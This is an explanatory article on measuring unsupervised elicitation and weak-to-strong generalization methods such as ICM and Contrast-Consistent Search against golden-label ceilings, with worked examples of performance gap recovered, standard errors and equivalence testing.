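# Golden labels as a ceiling in unsupervised elicitation experiments: how the comparison works and what a gap to it shows

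## Why methods that use no labels are tested on tasks that have them

Unsupervised elicitation tries to make a language model use knowledge it already has on a task, without giving it any correct answers for that task. Researchers want such methods for questions that people cannot answer or check reliably, but they develop them on questions whose answers they already have. They judge a method by how close it brings the model to the score that the same model reaches when it is given the answers. The answers that an experiment treats as correct are called golden labels, and the score the model reaches with them is the ceiling.

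*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) turns GSM8K, a collection of American grade-school math word problems, into a judging task. The model receives a problem with a finished solution and judges whether the solution is correct. In one item, Arnel has ten boxes of pencils. The solution adds 10 pencils to the 40 he shared with his friends, then divides the 50 by ten to get five pencils per box. The prompt ends with "I think this Claim is", and the model's verdict is whichever of True or False it chooses as the next word. In this task, a label is one True or False attached to one solution.

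### Base models, prompts, fine-tuning and probes

The model that judges the pencil solution is Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta with about eight billion weights (the numbers that training sets). Wen and colleagues use the base model, which has been trained only to predict the next word on a large body of text, not on demonstrations of good answers or on human ratings. A base model continues text and does not readily follow instructions, so researchers have to find a way to get a verdict on a solution from it.

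The easiest method is prompting, which leaves the model's weights unchanged. A zero-shot prompt contains only the item to be judged. A few-shot prompt adds some other solutions, each labeled True or False, and a many-shot prompt adds as many of these as fit. Fine-tuning changes the weights so that the labels in a training set become more probable as continuations. For the mathematics task, Wen and colleagues trained on 2,560 examples, going through them three times.

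A linear probe uses a language model's activations, the long lists of numbers the model computes to predict the next word, rather than the text it writes. The probe multiplies each number by a separate weight and adds up the results. Training changes only these few weights and leaves the language model as it was.

Any of the three can raise accuracy, by eliciting a skill the model already has or by teaching it one it lacked. A handful of labelled solutions might only show the model that the task is to check the arithmetic and not, say, the prose, while thousands might also make it better at checking arithmetic. Test scores do not separate these cases. As Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) point out in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, a model with a hidden skill and a model without it can start from the same zero-shot score, and both can improve with more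 data. They propose measuring information instead. They add up the model's loss on each training label when it first sees that label, then subtract the loss the finished model would have on the same number of fresh examples. The difference, in bits, estimates how much information that generalizes to new cases the labels put into the weights.

Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, separate elicitation from creation by what the model can practically produce within a finite budget of samples, search and training. Suppose a base model finds the flaw in a bad solution once in a hundred attempts. Training that makes it find the flaw nearly every time counts as elicitation on this account, however large the jump in accuracy, because the base model could already find it given enough attempts. The classification depends on the budget,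 so someone who allows only one attempt will say the same training created a new capability.

### Why anyone would do without labels

Developers usually make a base model useful by training it on demonstrations people write or on people's ratings of its outputs. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) points out that a model trained to imitate human text may repeat common misconceptions, and that a model trained to get high ratings from people may produce errors they cannot detect. A larger model does not fix either problem, because both come from the training signal.

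Reliable labels are harder to get as tasks become more difficult. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, give the example of a future assistant that writes a million lines of very complicated code, which no person could reliably check for safety or for faithfulness to the request. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, cite evidence that PhD holders and PhD students can already get as many as 40% of sufficiently specialised physics questions wrong, even though these questions have objective answers. For moral judgements, it is hard to say what the correct label is, because people reason from several moral frameworks and have biases. Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026) give this as their reason for trying unsupervised elicitation on moral judgements.

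The tasks that motivate this research need label-free methods because their labels are missing or untrustworthy. On such a task, the method marks each example True or False, but there is no trustworthy answer key to check the results against.

To simulate a task without labels, experimenters pick one with good labels, hide them from the method, and then use them for the comparison. Burns and colleagues (2023) say that they use ground truth for scientific purposes, and that nobody will have it for tasks that only superhuman models can do. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, acknowledge the same about their test set labels. Hase and colleagues list as a limitation that they could test only on data people had already labelled reliably, and that their results may not extend to, for instance, unsolved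 scientific questions.

On the mathematics task, the floor, the score from which improvement is measured, was zero-shot prompting. Wen and colleagues report that this was often no better than guessing, even with a highly optimised prompt. The method tested was Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), which searches for a set of labels that the model finds mutually predictable and that do not contradict one another. After fine-tuning on ICM's labels, the model judged 77.0% of the test solutions correctly. The same model fine-tuned on golden labels reached 78.1%, which is the ceiling. The gap is 1.1 percentage points, or about 33 of the 2,971 test solutions.

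There is good reason to read a golden-label "ceiling" as the score of one model under one procedure rather than a fixed limit. *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, by Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, used the same model and the same kind of mathematics items as Wen and colleagues, but put the golden labels in the prompt instead of fine-tuning on them. Accuracy reached roughly 68% with 16 examples, a ten-point difference from the fine-tuning result. The two figures are only roughly comparable because the prompt formats differed a little.

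### What each kind of method may see

Unsupervised elicitation has the strictest rules. In the version Canavan and colleagues define, the method gets a base model and unlabelled examples of the task, which here are problems and candidate solutions without their True or False labels. During training, it may not use any information about how many of the solutions are correct, about distracting features the model might rely on, or about whether each item has an objective answer. A person still writes the prompt that tells the model what to judge, and Wen and colleagues also supply the logical rule that two different answers to the same problem cannot both be right.

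Weak-to-strong generalization allows imperfect labels. A small model judges solutions, sometimes wrongly, and a larger model trains on those judgments. The small model stands in for a human supervising a system more capable than people. Burns and colleagues (2023) hoped that the strong model would do more than copy its supervisor's mistakes, because it should already represent the relevant concepts and training would only need to elicit them. When they fine-tuned GPT-4 on labels from a GPT-2-level model, it typically recovered about half of the performance gap between the two on language tasks, a fraction they call the performance gap recovered. Their ceiling is the strong model fine-tuned on ground truth, which they describe as "everything the strong model knows". Golden labels still enter the procedure indirectly, since the weak supervisor itself usually learned from them.

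In easy-to-hard generalization, the labels are correct but belong to easier questions than the ones being tested. Canavan and colleagues, for instance, trained a probe on labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger, then applied it to solutions of school mathematics problems. The hope is that the model represents correctness the same way in both tasks. Hase and colleagues used the model's zero-shot score on hard questions as the floor and its score after training on labelled hard questions as the ceiling. Training on easy questions usually closed 70% to 100% of the gap between the two. The percentage was lower when the easy questions were much easier than the hard ones. For college-level science and mathematics, it was 74% after prompting with eighth-grade questions and 57% with third-grade ones.

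The three overlap. Wen and colleagues describe unsupervised elicitation as the special case of weak-to-strong generalization that ignores the weak supervisor.

### Contrast-Consistent Search and its supervised reference

The early label-free method to which later work keeps returning is Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), from Burns and colleagues (2022). It trains a linear probe on the idea that a statement and its negation must have opposite truth values. For each yes-no question, CCS writes out one version with the answer "Yes" and one with the answer "No", runs the model on both, and collects the activations. It subtracts the average of all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and does likewise with the "No" versions, so that the mere presence of the word no longer tells the two apart. The probe then turns each version into a probability of being true, p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No".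 Training looks for the probe that makes the following sum as small as possible, averaged over all questions:

(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The left-hand term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. A useless probe that assigned 0.5 to everything would also meet this condition, so the other term penalises the probe unless one of the two probabilities is close to zero. To answer a question, CCS averages p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ and treats values above 0.5 as one answer and values below as the other. The formula cannot determine which side means "Yes", so for scoring, Burns and colleagues used whichever assignment gave the higher test accuracy.

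"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" tested CCS on ten datasets. Averaged over five models, CCS answered 71.2% of questions correctly, against 62.8% for zero-shot prompting and 67.2% for zero-shot prompting with its answers rebalanced to an even split. The bottom row of the results, marked "ceiling", is logistic regression, a linear probe trained on the same activations with the correct labels. It scored 83.7%.

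Besides ranking CCS, that supervised probe helps check whether CCS could work at all. CCS can work only if the activations contain a direction that separates true from false, which, as Burns and colleagues (2022) explain, means that an accurate probe could be trained with the labels. A high ceiling is therefore evidence that such a direction exists. A method without labels may still find a different feature. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved that arbitrary features can satisfy the consistency condition just as well as knowledge does.

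Papers from 2026 still use gold labels for comparison. *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) uses ICM to predict the answers of different personas and compares it with few-shot prompts that contain gold labels, where "gold" means the majority answer for that persona. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) compares weak-to-strong reward models, which score a chatbot's replies, with a strong model trained on gold labels. Within a single domain, its best method scored 0.11 points above that reference on average, so the reference is not a true maximum. On domains the student model had not trained on, the same method scored 5.45 points below a model with gold labels from the new domain.

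### Two tempting inferences

People mainly want to know whether unsupervised methods work on tasks without an answer key. To infer that from a small gap on school mathematics, one has to assume that the ceiling was hard to reach and that the two kinds of task are alike in the ways that matter. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) calls it "a surprising feat" that unsupervised methods have matched fine-tuning on golden labels, and 77.0 against 78.1 on the mathematics task does look like success. But Shrivastava and colleagues doubt that the ceiling was hard to reach. They got close to it with much simpler techniques and concluded that closing most of the gap on datasets like this one is "not a very high bar".

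A large gap suggests that the method failed to elicit some of the model's knowledge. Burns and colleagues (2022) found a 12.5-point gap between CCS and the supervised probe, and they list closing it among the remaining improvements. This reading assumes that training on golden labels only elicits knowledge the model already has. If training also adds knowledge, part of the gap is knowledge that no label-free method could have elicited. When Shrivastava and colleagues enlarged the training set from roughly 2,000 examples to 30,000, fine-tuning on golden labels gained about ten points, while their label-free methods mostly gained nothing. They think the larger runs probably taught the model something new.

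## How the gap to the ceiling is calculated

The 1.1-point gap on school mathematics and the 12.5-point gap for CCS are each the difference between two accuracies. Weak-to-strong experiments usually also report a ratio, the performance gap recovered (PGR), which depends on the starting accuracy as well. Two experiments can rank differently by gap than by PGR, and the error on a PGR can be much larger than the errors on the accuracies used to calculate it.

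### Three training runs

Most of the tasks in Burns and colleagues (2023) are public language datasets, which they turn into yes-or-no questions. A multiple-choice question, for instance, becomes several pairs of question and answer, half of them correct. For every task, they split the training data in two and train three models. The weak supervisor trains on one half with the correct labels, and its test score is the floor. It then labels the other half, and a large model, the student, trains on those labels. A fresh copy of the large model trains on correct labels, and its test score is the ceiling.

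Guo and Yang (2024), in *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment*, train the ceiling model on the same questions as the student, so the two runs differ only in their labels. Dong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Discrepancies are Virtue*, train the ceiling model on the supervisor's examples as well as the student's. A student with perfect labels could then still fall short of the ceiling, because it trained on less data.

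From the three test scores, Burns and colleagues compute

PGR = (method − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

where the method's score is the student's. In one of their experiments, AlexNet, an old image classifier, labels photographs for two newer vision models that saw no labels in pretraining. AlexNet is right on 56.6% of test photographs. The smaller of the two students reaches 60.7% with AlexNet's labels and 63.7% with correct ones, so it makes 4.1 of the 7.1 points it could have gained, a PGR of 0.58. The larger student reaches 64.2% with AlexNet's labels and 74.9% with correct ones, a PGR of 0.42. It is the more accurate of the two, but its ceiling rose by more than its own score did.

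A PGR of 1 means that the method scored as high as the model with golden labels, and a PGR of 0 means that it scored the same as the floor. A student that copied its supervisor's answer on every test item, including the mistakes, would get 0.

A negative PGR means that training on the weak labels left the student worse than its supervisor. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2026) reports several negative values on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions. With one standard technique, which rewards the student for being confident in its own answers, the student scored 62.2%. The supervisor scored 64.9% and the ceiling was 89.9%, so the PGR was −0.11.

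Values above 1 also occur. In *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 70B on filtered answers from a smaller Llama model. The 70B model solved 81.5% of the GSM8K test problems, compared with 80.4% when trained on golden labels and 74.8% for the smaller model, which gives a PGR of 1.2. Since a model cannot recover more than it knows, either training on golden labels was not the best way to bring out its knowledge, or the difference is due to chance. Chance is a possible explanation because the 70B model beat the ceiling by about 15 problems out of 1,319, and 81.5% was the best result from 16 settings of the full method.

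### What happens when the floor moves

The formula can be rearranged to show how the two measures are related:

PGR = 1 − gap / (ceiling − floor)

The floor affects PGR but not the gap. As long as the method is below the ceiling, a lower floor gives a higher PGR. The CCS results illustrate this because the experiment included more than one candidate for the floor. CCS averaged 71.2% and the supervised probe 83.7%.

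| Floor | Floor's score | Gap in points | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flipping a coin | 50.0 | 12.5 | 0.63 |
| Zero-shot prompting | 62.8 | 12.5 | 0.40 |
| Zero-shot prompting, answers rebalanced | 67.2 | 12.5 | 0.24 |

All three floors are defensible, and someone who wanted a good headline could choose the coin.

In weak-to-strong work the floor is normally the supervisor's performance, so a student that beats its supervisor can have a positive PGR even if training made it worse. On chess puzzles, Burns and colleagues found that some students with very weak supervisors did worse than the same large model with no fine-tuning. Shi and colleagues use a small chat model as its developer released it for the floor, whereas Burns and colleagues first fine-tune a small model on the task, so PGRs from the two papers are not directly comparable.

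Lang and colleagues trained the same student, Qwen-14B, with two different supervisors on SciQ, a set of science questions. The student's ceiling was 93.4% in both cases. It reached 77.9% with GPT-2 as supervisor (64.7%) and 88.1% with Qwen-1.8B (83.8%). PGR is nearly the same in the two cases, 0.46 and 0.45, but the gap to the ceiling shrinks from 15.5 points to 5.3. PGR is more useful for studying how far students surpass their supervisors, while the gap is more useful to someone who has to rely on the student's answers.

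Neither number shows whether the weak labels were worth using, because the large model could have been trained directly on the correct labels that the supervisor learned from. Dong and colleagues therefore add another measure, which divides the error of a large model trained on only those correct labels by the error of the student. A ratio below 1 means that direct training gave the lower error, so the weak-to-strong step was wasted effort. In one of their simulations, where the weak and strong models relied on largely the same features of the data, the student beat its supervisor but not the directly trained model.

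Moving the ceiling changes both PGR and the gap, so the ceiling run should get every improvement that the method gets, apart from the labels. Burns and colleagues trained models to predict which of two chatbot replies people prefer. An extra round of training on the text of the replies, without the preferences, helped both the student and the model trained on golden labels, so they raised the ceiling to match. PGR still improved by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points, but measuring it against the old ceiling would have overstated the improvement.

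PGR over several tasks can be calculated by averaging the tasks' ratios or by averaging their scores, floors and ceilings before dividing, and the two can give very different results. Suppose a method scores 75 on a task with floor 60 and ceiling 90, and 72 on a task with floor 75 and ceiling 78. The PGRs are 0.5 and −1, which average to −0.25, but averaging before dividing gives 0.36. For their language tasks, Burns and colleagues report the median over datasets, which a single extreme ratio has little effect on.

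### How large the error on PGR is

The task with floor 75 and ceiling 78 did the damage in that average because its denominator is only three points. The same thing makes PGR fragile on a single task. Every measured score has a standard error, the typical distance between the score on this test set and the score on an unlimited supply of similar items. Write D for the ceiling minus the floor. If the method's score is one point too high, PGR is too high by 1/D. If the ceiling is one point too high, PGR is too low by about PGR/D, and if the floor is one point too high, PGR is too low by about (1 − PGR)/D. Independent errors add up as squares, so

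standard error of PGR ≈ √[s_m² + PGR²·s_c² + (1 − PGR)²·s_f²] / (ceiling − floor)

where s_m, s_c and s_f are the standard errors of the method, the ceiling and the floor.

In two invented experiments, every score has a standard error of one point and the method has just about reached the ceiling. PGR is near 1, so the floor's error drops out and the standard error of PGR is √2, or about 1.4 points, divided by the range from floor to ceiling. With a floor of 60 and a ceiling of 90, that is 1.4/30, or about 0.05. A 95% interval extends roughly two standard errors each way, so it runs from 0.9 to 1.1. With a floor of 75 and a ceiling of 78, the standard error is 1.4/3, or about 0.47, and the interval runs from about 0.1 to 1.9, so the method may have recovered almost nothing. The gap in points has a standard error of 1.4 points in both experiments.

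Even this is optimistic for the three-point range, because the formula is an approximation that works when D is large compared with its error. Here D is 3 with an error of 1.4, so about one in sixty repeats of the experiment would put the measured ceiling at or below the measured floor.

The errors are usually not independent either, because all three models answer the same test items and an easy batch of items raises all three scores. To allow for this, give each answer 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and for every item compute

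method − PGR·ceiling − (1 − PGR)·floor

These values average zero over the test set. Dividing their standard deviation by D and by the square root of the number of items gives the part of PGR's standard error that comes from the choice of test items.

Some published experiments have denominators this small. Guo and Yang used Mistral-7B to supervise Llama 3 8B on GSM8K, where the problems were hard because the models had to answer before any reasoning. The supervisor solved 11.6% and the ceiling model 12.6%, a difference of about 13 problems. The plain student solved 9.2%, for a reported PGR of −2.43. When the training gave more weight to the supervisor's more consistent answers, the student solved 12.4%, an improvement of 3.2 points, and PGR rose to 0.85.

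With the same pair of models, the supervisor beat the ceiling on two other tasks. On HellaSwag, where the model picks the most plausible ending for a passage, Mistral scored 89.4% and Llama 3 with golden labels scored 89.1%. On the ETHICS commonsense questions, which ask whether an action is morally acceptable, the scores were 89.4% and 86.5%. Guo and Yang call PGR invalid in such cases and leave the cells empty. They are right to do so, because a negative denominator reverses the scale. On HellaSwag, the plain student scored 86.6%, below both reference models, but its PGR would be about +9. Their best student scored 90.0%, above both, but its PGR would be about −2.

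The HellaSwag reversal amounts to 15 items out of 5,000 and may be chance. A simpler explanation for both tasks is that Mistral was probably the better model and should have been the student instead of the teacher. When Guo and Yang used Mistral as the student of a weaker model, its ceilings were 90.2% on HellaSwag and 89.8% on ETHICS, higher than Llama 3's.

A larger test set can also change the PGR. Shi and colleagues first tested on 500 problems from MATH, a collection of competition mathematics, and then checked a DeepSeek student on 5,000. The floor fell from 11.4% to 9.3% and the ceiling rose from 19.6% to 20.1%. One version of their method had matched the ceiling exactly on the 500 problems, but its PGR was 0.76 on the 5,000. Another version's PGR fell from 1.20 to 0.99.

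The student matched the ceiling on the 500-problem set, but on the larger set its score was two points lower and the ceiling was half a point higher, so its PGR fell from 1 to 0.76. Shi and colleagues consider the small set reliable and attribute the lower values to the weaker floor. A weaker floor cannot explain this drop, because it leaves PGR at 1 for a method level with the ceiling and raises PGR for a method below it.

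### Why "no significant difference" is not equality

Reporting the gap in points avoids the problem with denominators, but it doesn't settle how small a gap must be to count as closed. Papers often treat the gap as closed when the difference from the ceiling is not statistically significant, but with a small enough test set, the difference between almost any two models will not be significant.

Suppose a test has 1,000 items, and the model trained with golden labels gets 780 right while the label-free method gets 770, a gap of one percentage point. If the two scores are treated as separate samples, the standard error of the gap is 1.9 points, and the 95% interval extends from 2.7 points in the label-free method's favor to 4.7 points against it. The gap is not statistically significant, but the label-free method could plausibly be four points worse. By the same calculation, the 1.1-point gap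 between ICM and golden labels on school mathematics is about one standard error.

#### Comparing answers item by item

Both models answered the same 1,000 items, so it is better to compare them item by item. Say both are right on 720 items and both wrong on 170, the golden-label model alone is right on 60, and the method's model alone is right on 50. Only the 110 items that just one model got right contribute to the uncertainty. The standard error falls to 1.05 points, and the interval narrows to between 1.1 points ahead and 3.1 points behind for the method's model.

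*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends reporting these paired differences with their standard errors. The standard error is the standard deviation of the per-item differences between the two models' scores, divided by the square root of the number of items. Calculating it requires each model's answer to each item, so a reader who has only the two accuracies cannot do it. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends the calculation to more than two models.

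Paired tests do not always show whether a small gap is real. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) examined seven pairs of models on a public leaderboard that were within two points of each other, about the size of gap that elicitation papers tend to highlight. For six pairs, none of four paired tests found a significant difference. For the seventh, the result depended on the test, with p-values of 0.049 and 0.054 on either side of the usual 0.05 threshold.

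#### Setting a margin in advance

Showing that two models are about equally good requires an equivalence test. The researcher first chooses a margin, the largest difference that would not matter in practice, and treats the models as equivalent only if the data rule out a larger one. The usual procedure checks whether the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely within the margin. In the example with 1,000 items, this interval runs from 0.7 points ahead to 2.7 points behind. It includes zero and extends past a margin of two points, so the experiment shows neither a difference nor equivalence. With the same one-point gap and the same rate of disagreement between the models, showing equivalence would take about 3,000 items.

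With a margin of three points, the 1,000 items are enough. So researchers have to choose the margin before they see the results. Otherwise they can pick one that the method is sure to pass. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) fixed the bounds of its equivalence tests in advance, using a method adapted from earlier work by Kaplan. In elicitation experiments, a sensible margin depends on the floor. Two points are a fifteenth of the possible gain when the floor is 30 points below the ceiling, but two thirds when it is three points below.

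#### Items that belong together

All of these intervals assume that the 1,000 items are independent, but often they are not. When Burns and colleagues turn one multiple-choice question into several items, a model that misunderstands the question may get all of them wrong together. Wen and colleagues' mathematics task likewise includes different solutions to the same problem.

Suppose the 1,000 items are 250 problems with four solutions each, and the difference between the two models has a correlation of 0.2 among solutions to the same problem. The variance grows by a factor of 1 + 3 × 0.2 = 1.6, and the standard error rises from 1.05 to 1.33 points. The 90% interval then extends to 3.2 points behind, so the method fails even the three-point margin. Another way to estimate the interval is to draw whole problems at random, with all their solutions, and recompute the gap many times. *evalci*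 (2026), a software library for comparing evaluation results, does this.

Ignoring such matters seems common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites Messing's 2026 finding that the standard errors in typical language-model evaluations are 40 to 60% too small.

#### Differences between training runs

Adding more test items does not remove the variation between training runs. Two copies of the same model, fine-tuned on the same labels but with the examples in a different random order, will usually get somewhat different scores. An interval based on test items describes only the particular models that were trained, so it is not enough to support a claim about the method, which also has to cover the models that other runs would have produced.

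If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of one point, for both the method and the ceiling, then with a single run of each, the standard error of the gap in the example rises from 1.05 to about 1.8 points, before any allowance for related items. Five runs of each bring it down to about 1.2. Dong and colleagues repeat their simulations 40 times and their age-estimation experiments on photographs ten times, but their models are linear and take little compute to train. Fine-tuning a large language model ten times, and another ten times with golden labels, takes much more compute.

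A check that takes less compute is to train the golden-label model a second time with a new random seed and compare the two ceilings. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* includes a similar null test, which compares two samples from the same model, so any difference it finds must be noise. If the two ceilings are two points apart, a one-point gap between the method and either of them could easily be due to random variation in training.

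## Internal Coherence Maximization measured against golden labels

Wen and colleagues' test of Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), published in June 2025 and later revised, made golden labels a prominent yardstick for unsupervised elicitation. ICM labels a set of examples using only a base model and a rule about which labels contradict each other.

### How ICM scores a set of labels

ICM gives a score to a whole set of labels and then searches for a set that scores highly. Most of the score comes from what Wen and colleagues call mutual predictability. To calculate it, ICM hides the label of one example, puts all the other labelled examples in the prompt, and looks up the probability that the base model gives to the hidden label. It does this for every example and adds up the logarithms:

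P(D) = Σ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled examples)

Here D is the labelled set, xᵢ is an example and yᵢ is its label. The logarithm is zero when the model is certain of the hidden label and negative otherwise, so a perfect score is zero. Labels score well if they follow a pattern the model can pick up from the other examples. The hope is that the model picks up correctness more easily than any other pattern.

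Unfortunately, "True on everything" is also an easy pattern. ICM therefore subtracts a penalty, I(D), which counts the pairs of labels that contradict each other. In the mathematics task, two solutions with different answers to the same problem cannot both be True. In tasks that compare two texts, "A is better than B" contradicts "B is better than A". The full score is

U(D) = α·P(D) − I(D)

where α sets how much predictability counts relative to contradictions. Wen and colleagues always started with α at 50 and sometimes lowered it to 20 or 30 when the search was rejecting too many labels. They based this on the speed of the search and did not look at any validation data.

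This example uses four claims: 5+5=8, 5+5=10, 3+4=7 and 2+6=9. The probabilities in the table are invented, and for simplicity each row gives all four labels the same probability. The penalty counts each contradictory pair in both orders, so a single contradiction adds 2 to the total.

| Labels, in the order above | Probability of each label given the other three | P | I | U with α = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
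| True, False, True, False | 0.50 | −2.77 | 0 | −138.6 |
| False, True, True, False (correct) | 0.90 | −0.42 | 0 | −21.1 |
| True, True, True, True | 0.95 | −0.21 | 2 | −12.3 |

The correct labels easily beat the patternless ones in the top row, but labelling everything True beats both. With α at 50, the penalty of 2 has no more effect than a drop in one label's probability from 0.95 to about 0.91. This may be why Wen and colleagues found that maximising U still left many contradictions, and why they added a step that repairs them directly.

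The rule for mathematics also has a loophole. It forbids two True labels but not two False ones, so labelling all four claims False would incur no penalty.

### The search for a high-scoring set

A set of 2,560 examples has 2²⁵⁶⁰ possible labellings, far too many to try. ICM starts with a few examples, typically eight, gives them random labels, and then adds more examples. When Wen and colleagues labelled every example at the start, either randomly or with zero-shot predictions, the search often got stuck in a bad labelling. With no labelled examples, the model had too little context to understand the task and did little better than chance.

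At each step, ICM picks an example and gives it the label to which the model assigns the higher probability, given the current set. The example may already have a label, which lets the search correct earlier mistakes. Unlabelled examples that could contradict something in the set are much more likely to be picked, for instance 100 times more likely. If the new label does contradict an existing one, ICM tries each consistent way of labelling the pair and keeps the one with the highest U.

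Wen and colleagues use simple sums to show how ICM repairs contradictory labels. The current set labels 5+5=8 and 3+4=7 as True and has a score of −0.2. ICM picks 5+5=10 and labels it True, which contradicts 5+5=8. Labeling 5+5=8 True and 5+5=10 False gives a score of −8.3, while the reverse gives −0.3, so ICM chooses the reverse. It makes this repair before deciding whether to accept the new label, because otherwise a wrong label already in the set could keep out a correct one.

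Even after the swap, −0.3 is slightly worse than −0.2. This will happen often, since each additional label contributes a logarithm that is zero or negative. The total can rise only if the new label makes the others easier to predict. ICM accepts every improvement, and it also accepts some steps that lower the score, an idea it takes from an optimisation method called simulated annealing. If U changes by a negative amount Δ, ICM accepts the step with probability e^(Δ/T), where T is a "temperature" that falls with the number of steps n:

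T = max(0.01, 10 / (1 + 0.99·log n))

At the first step, T is 10 and ICM would accept the drop of 0.1 in the example 99% of the time. After 2,560 steps, T is about 1.1 (using natural logarithms) and ICM would accept it 92% of the time. The real search accepts such drops much less often because α multiplies P. If P fell by 0.1 with α at 50, U would fall by 5, and the chance of acceptance would be 61% at the first step and about 1% after 2,560.

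To label 128 examples, ICM took an average of 2.0 iterations per example on Alpaca (a set of chatbot replies), 2.5 on TruthfulQA (questions about common misconceptions) and 3.9 on mathematics. Wen and colleagues originally reported these numbers as forward passes (single runs of the model), but the revised paper calls them iterations. An iteration takes more compute than a forward pass because it has to calculate P, which needs one forward pass for every label in the set. Shrivastava and colleagues, who tried to replicate the experiment, calculate that n examples need at least about n/2 forward passes each, so the total grows with the square of n. Labelling 256 examples with the 70-billion-weight Llama took them hours on four high-end Nvidia processors (H200s).

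ICM does not work with long texts because the other examples all have to fit in the prompt. For the data used to train a commercial assistant, Wen and colleagues wrote a version that replaces the prompt with fine-tuning. It starts with the model's own labels for all the data and splits the data into several parts. It then relabels each part using a copy of the model fine-tuned on the labels of all the other parts. Where labels contradict each other, it keeps the one the model is most confident about and changes the rest to fit.

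#### Bad starts and missing rules

ICM starts with eight random labels, which could all be wrong. A completely reversed labelling can be as consistent as the correct one, which is also a problem for Contrast-Consistent Search. Wen and colleagues tested ICM on TruthfulQA with Llama 8B, starting from golden labels, random labels or entirely wrong ones. Random labels did about as well on average as golden ones, with slightly more variation between runs. Entirely wrong labels caused a moderate drop in accuracy but no collapse. ICM may recover because its labels are the words True and False, whose meanings a language model has already learned, but the experiment did not test that explanation.

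Wen and colleagues also ran ICM without the consistency rule. On TruthfulQA, it rarely gave every example the same label, and accuracy was only moderately worse. On Alpaca, it almost always gave every example the same label, so the rule was essential there. They conclude that good labels come mainly from mutual predictability, and that the rule mostly protects against occasional failures.

### Four tasks and two kinds of ceiling

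The pencil solutions come from the mathematics task, which is built from GSM8K. TruthfulQA offers several answers per question, and the model judges each one separately. One answer is that San Francisco and Los Angeles get less rainfall than Boston. Alpaca contains pairs of replies to a user's request, such as a request for a medium-level sudoku puzzle, and the model judges whether reply A is more helpful and harmless than reply B. For author gender, the model sees two blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and judges which is more likely to be the man's. The bloggers stated their own gender in the source collection.

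Wen and colleagues used the base models Llama 3.1 8B for mathematics and Llama 3.1 70B for the other tasks. Mathematics had 2,560 training examples and 2,971 test examples, TruthfulQA had 2,560 and 1,000, and Alpaca had 2,048 and 933.

The golden labels come from different sources. For mathematics, a solution counts as correct only if both its final answer and its intermediate steps are right. Anthropic's chat model Claude 3.5 Sonnet checked the steps against those supplied with GSM8K. For the Alpaca test set, the golden label is the majority vote of four people.

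"Golden Label" refers to two baselines. One is many-shot prompting with as many correctly labelled examples as fit in the model's context, which for Alpaca was 160. The other is fine-tuning on correct labels for the training set. Their scores differed by ten points on mathematics. The main comparison on mathematics, TruthfulQA and Alpaca is between fine-tuned models. Shrivastava and colleagues point out that Wen and colleagues have no fine-tuning result for ICM on author gender, so the ceiling there is a prompted model's score.

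### How close ICM came

| Task | Zero-shot floor | ICM | Golden labels | Gap in points | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (8B) | 48 | 77.0 | 78.1 | 1.1 | 0.96 |
| TruthfulQA (70B) | 60 | 90.9 | 92.0 | 1.1 | 0.97 |
| Author gender (70B) | about 65 | 79.7 | 80.5 | 0.8 | 0.95 |

For mathematics and TruthfulQA, Wen and colleagues averaged the scores of three runs. They say that ICM "matches the ceiling performance of golden supervision". ICM scores slightly lower in all three rows, so "matches" must mean that the differences are too small to matter or to measure.

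If the ICM and golden-label scores are treated as separate samples, the 95% interval for the gap on mathematics runs from ICM scoring 1.0 point higher to ICM scoring 3.2 points lower. On TruthfulQA, where the gap is 11 answers out of 1,000, the interval runs from 1.3 points higher to 3.5 points lower. Across the two tasks pooled, ICM scores 1.1 points lower, with a standard error of about 0.8. Even without allowing for related items or differences between training runs, the scores are compatible both with ICM being as good as golden labels and with it being a few points worse.

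The PGR is more reliable, because the ceiling is at least 30 points above the floor in both tasks. Its standard error from the choice of test items is about 0.04, so ICM very likely recovered at least nine tenths of the improvement that golden labels brought. That is a weaker claim than equality, but still a striking result for a method that was given no labels.

A different floor would not change the PGR much. The zero-shot score of 48% on mathematics is below chance, but if better prompting had raised it by ten points, the PGR would fall only from 0.96 to 0.95. The same increase on TruthfulQA would lower the PGR from 0.97 to 0.95.

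ICM also beat the chat versions of Llama, which Meta had trained on large amounts of human feedback, by a wide margin. Wen and colleagues take the popularity of the three benchmarks as a sign that commercial chat models are already heavily optimised for them. But in *Unsupervised Elicitation*, a blog post about the same experiments, Wen, Ankner and colleagues say that, to their knowledge, the Llama chat model was not directly trained on these tasks. That makes it a rather easy baseline to beat for a model fine-tuned on one of them.

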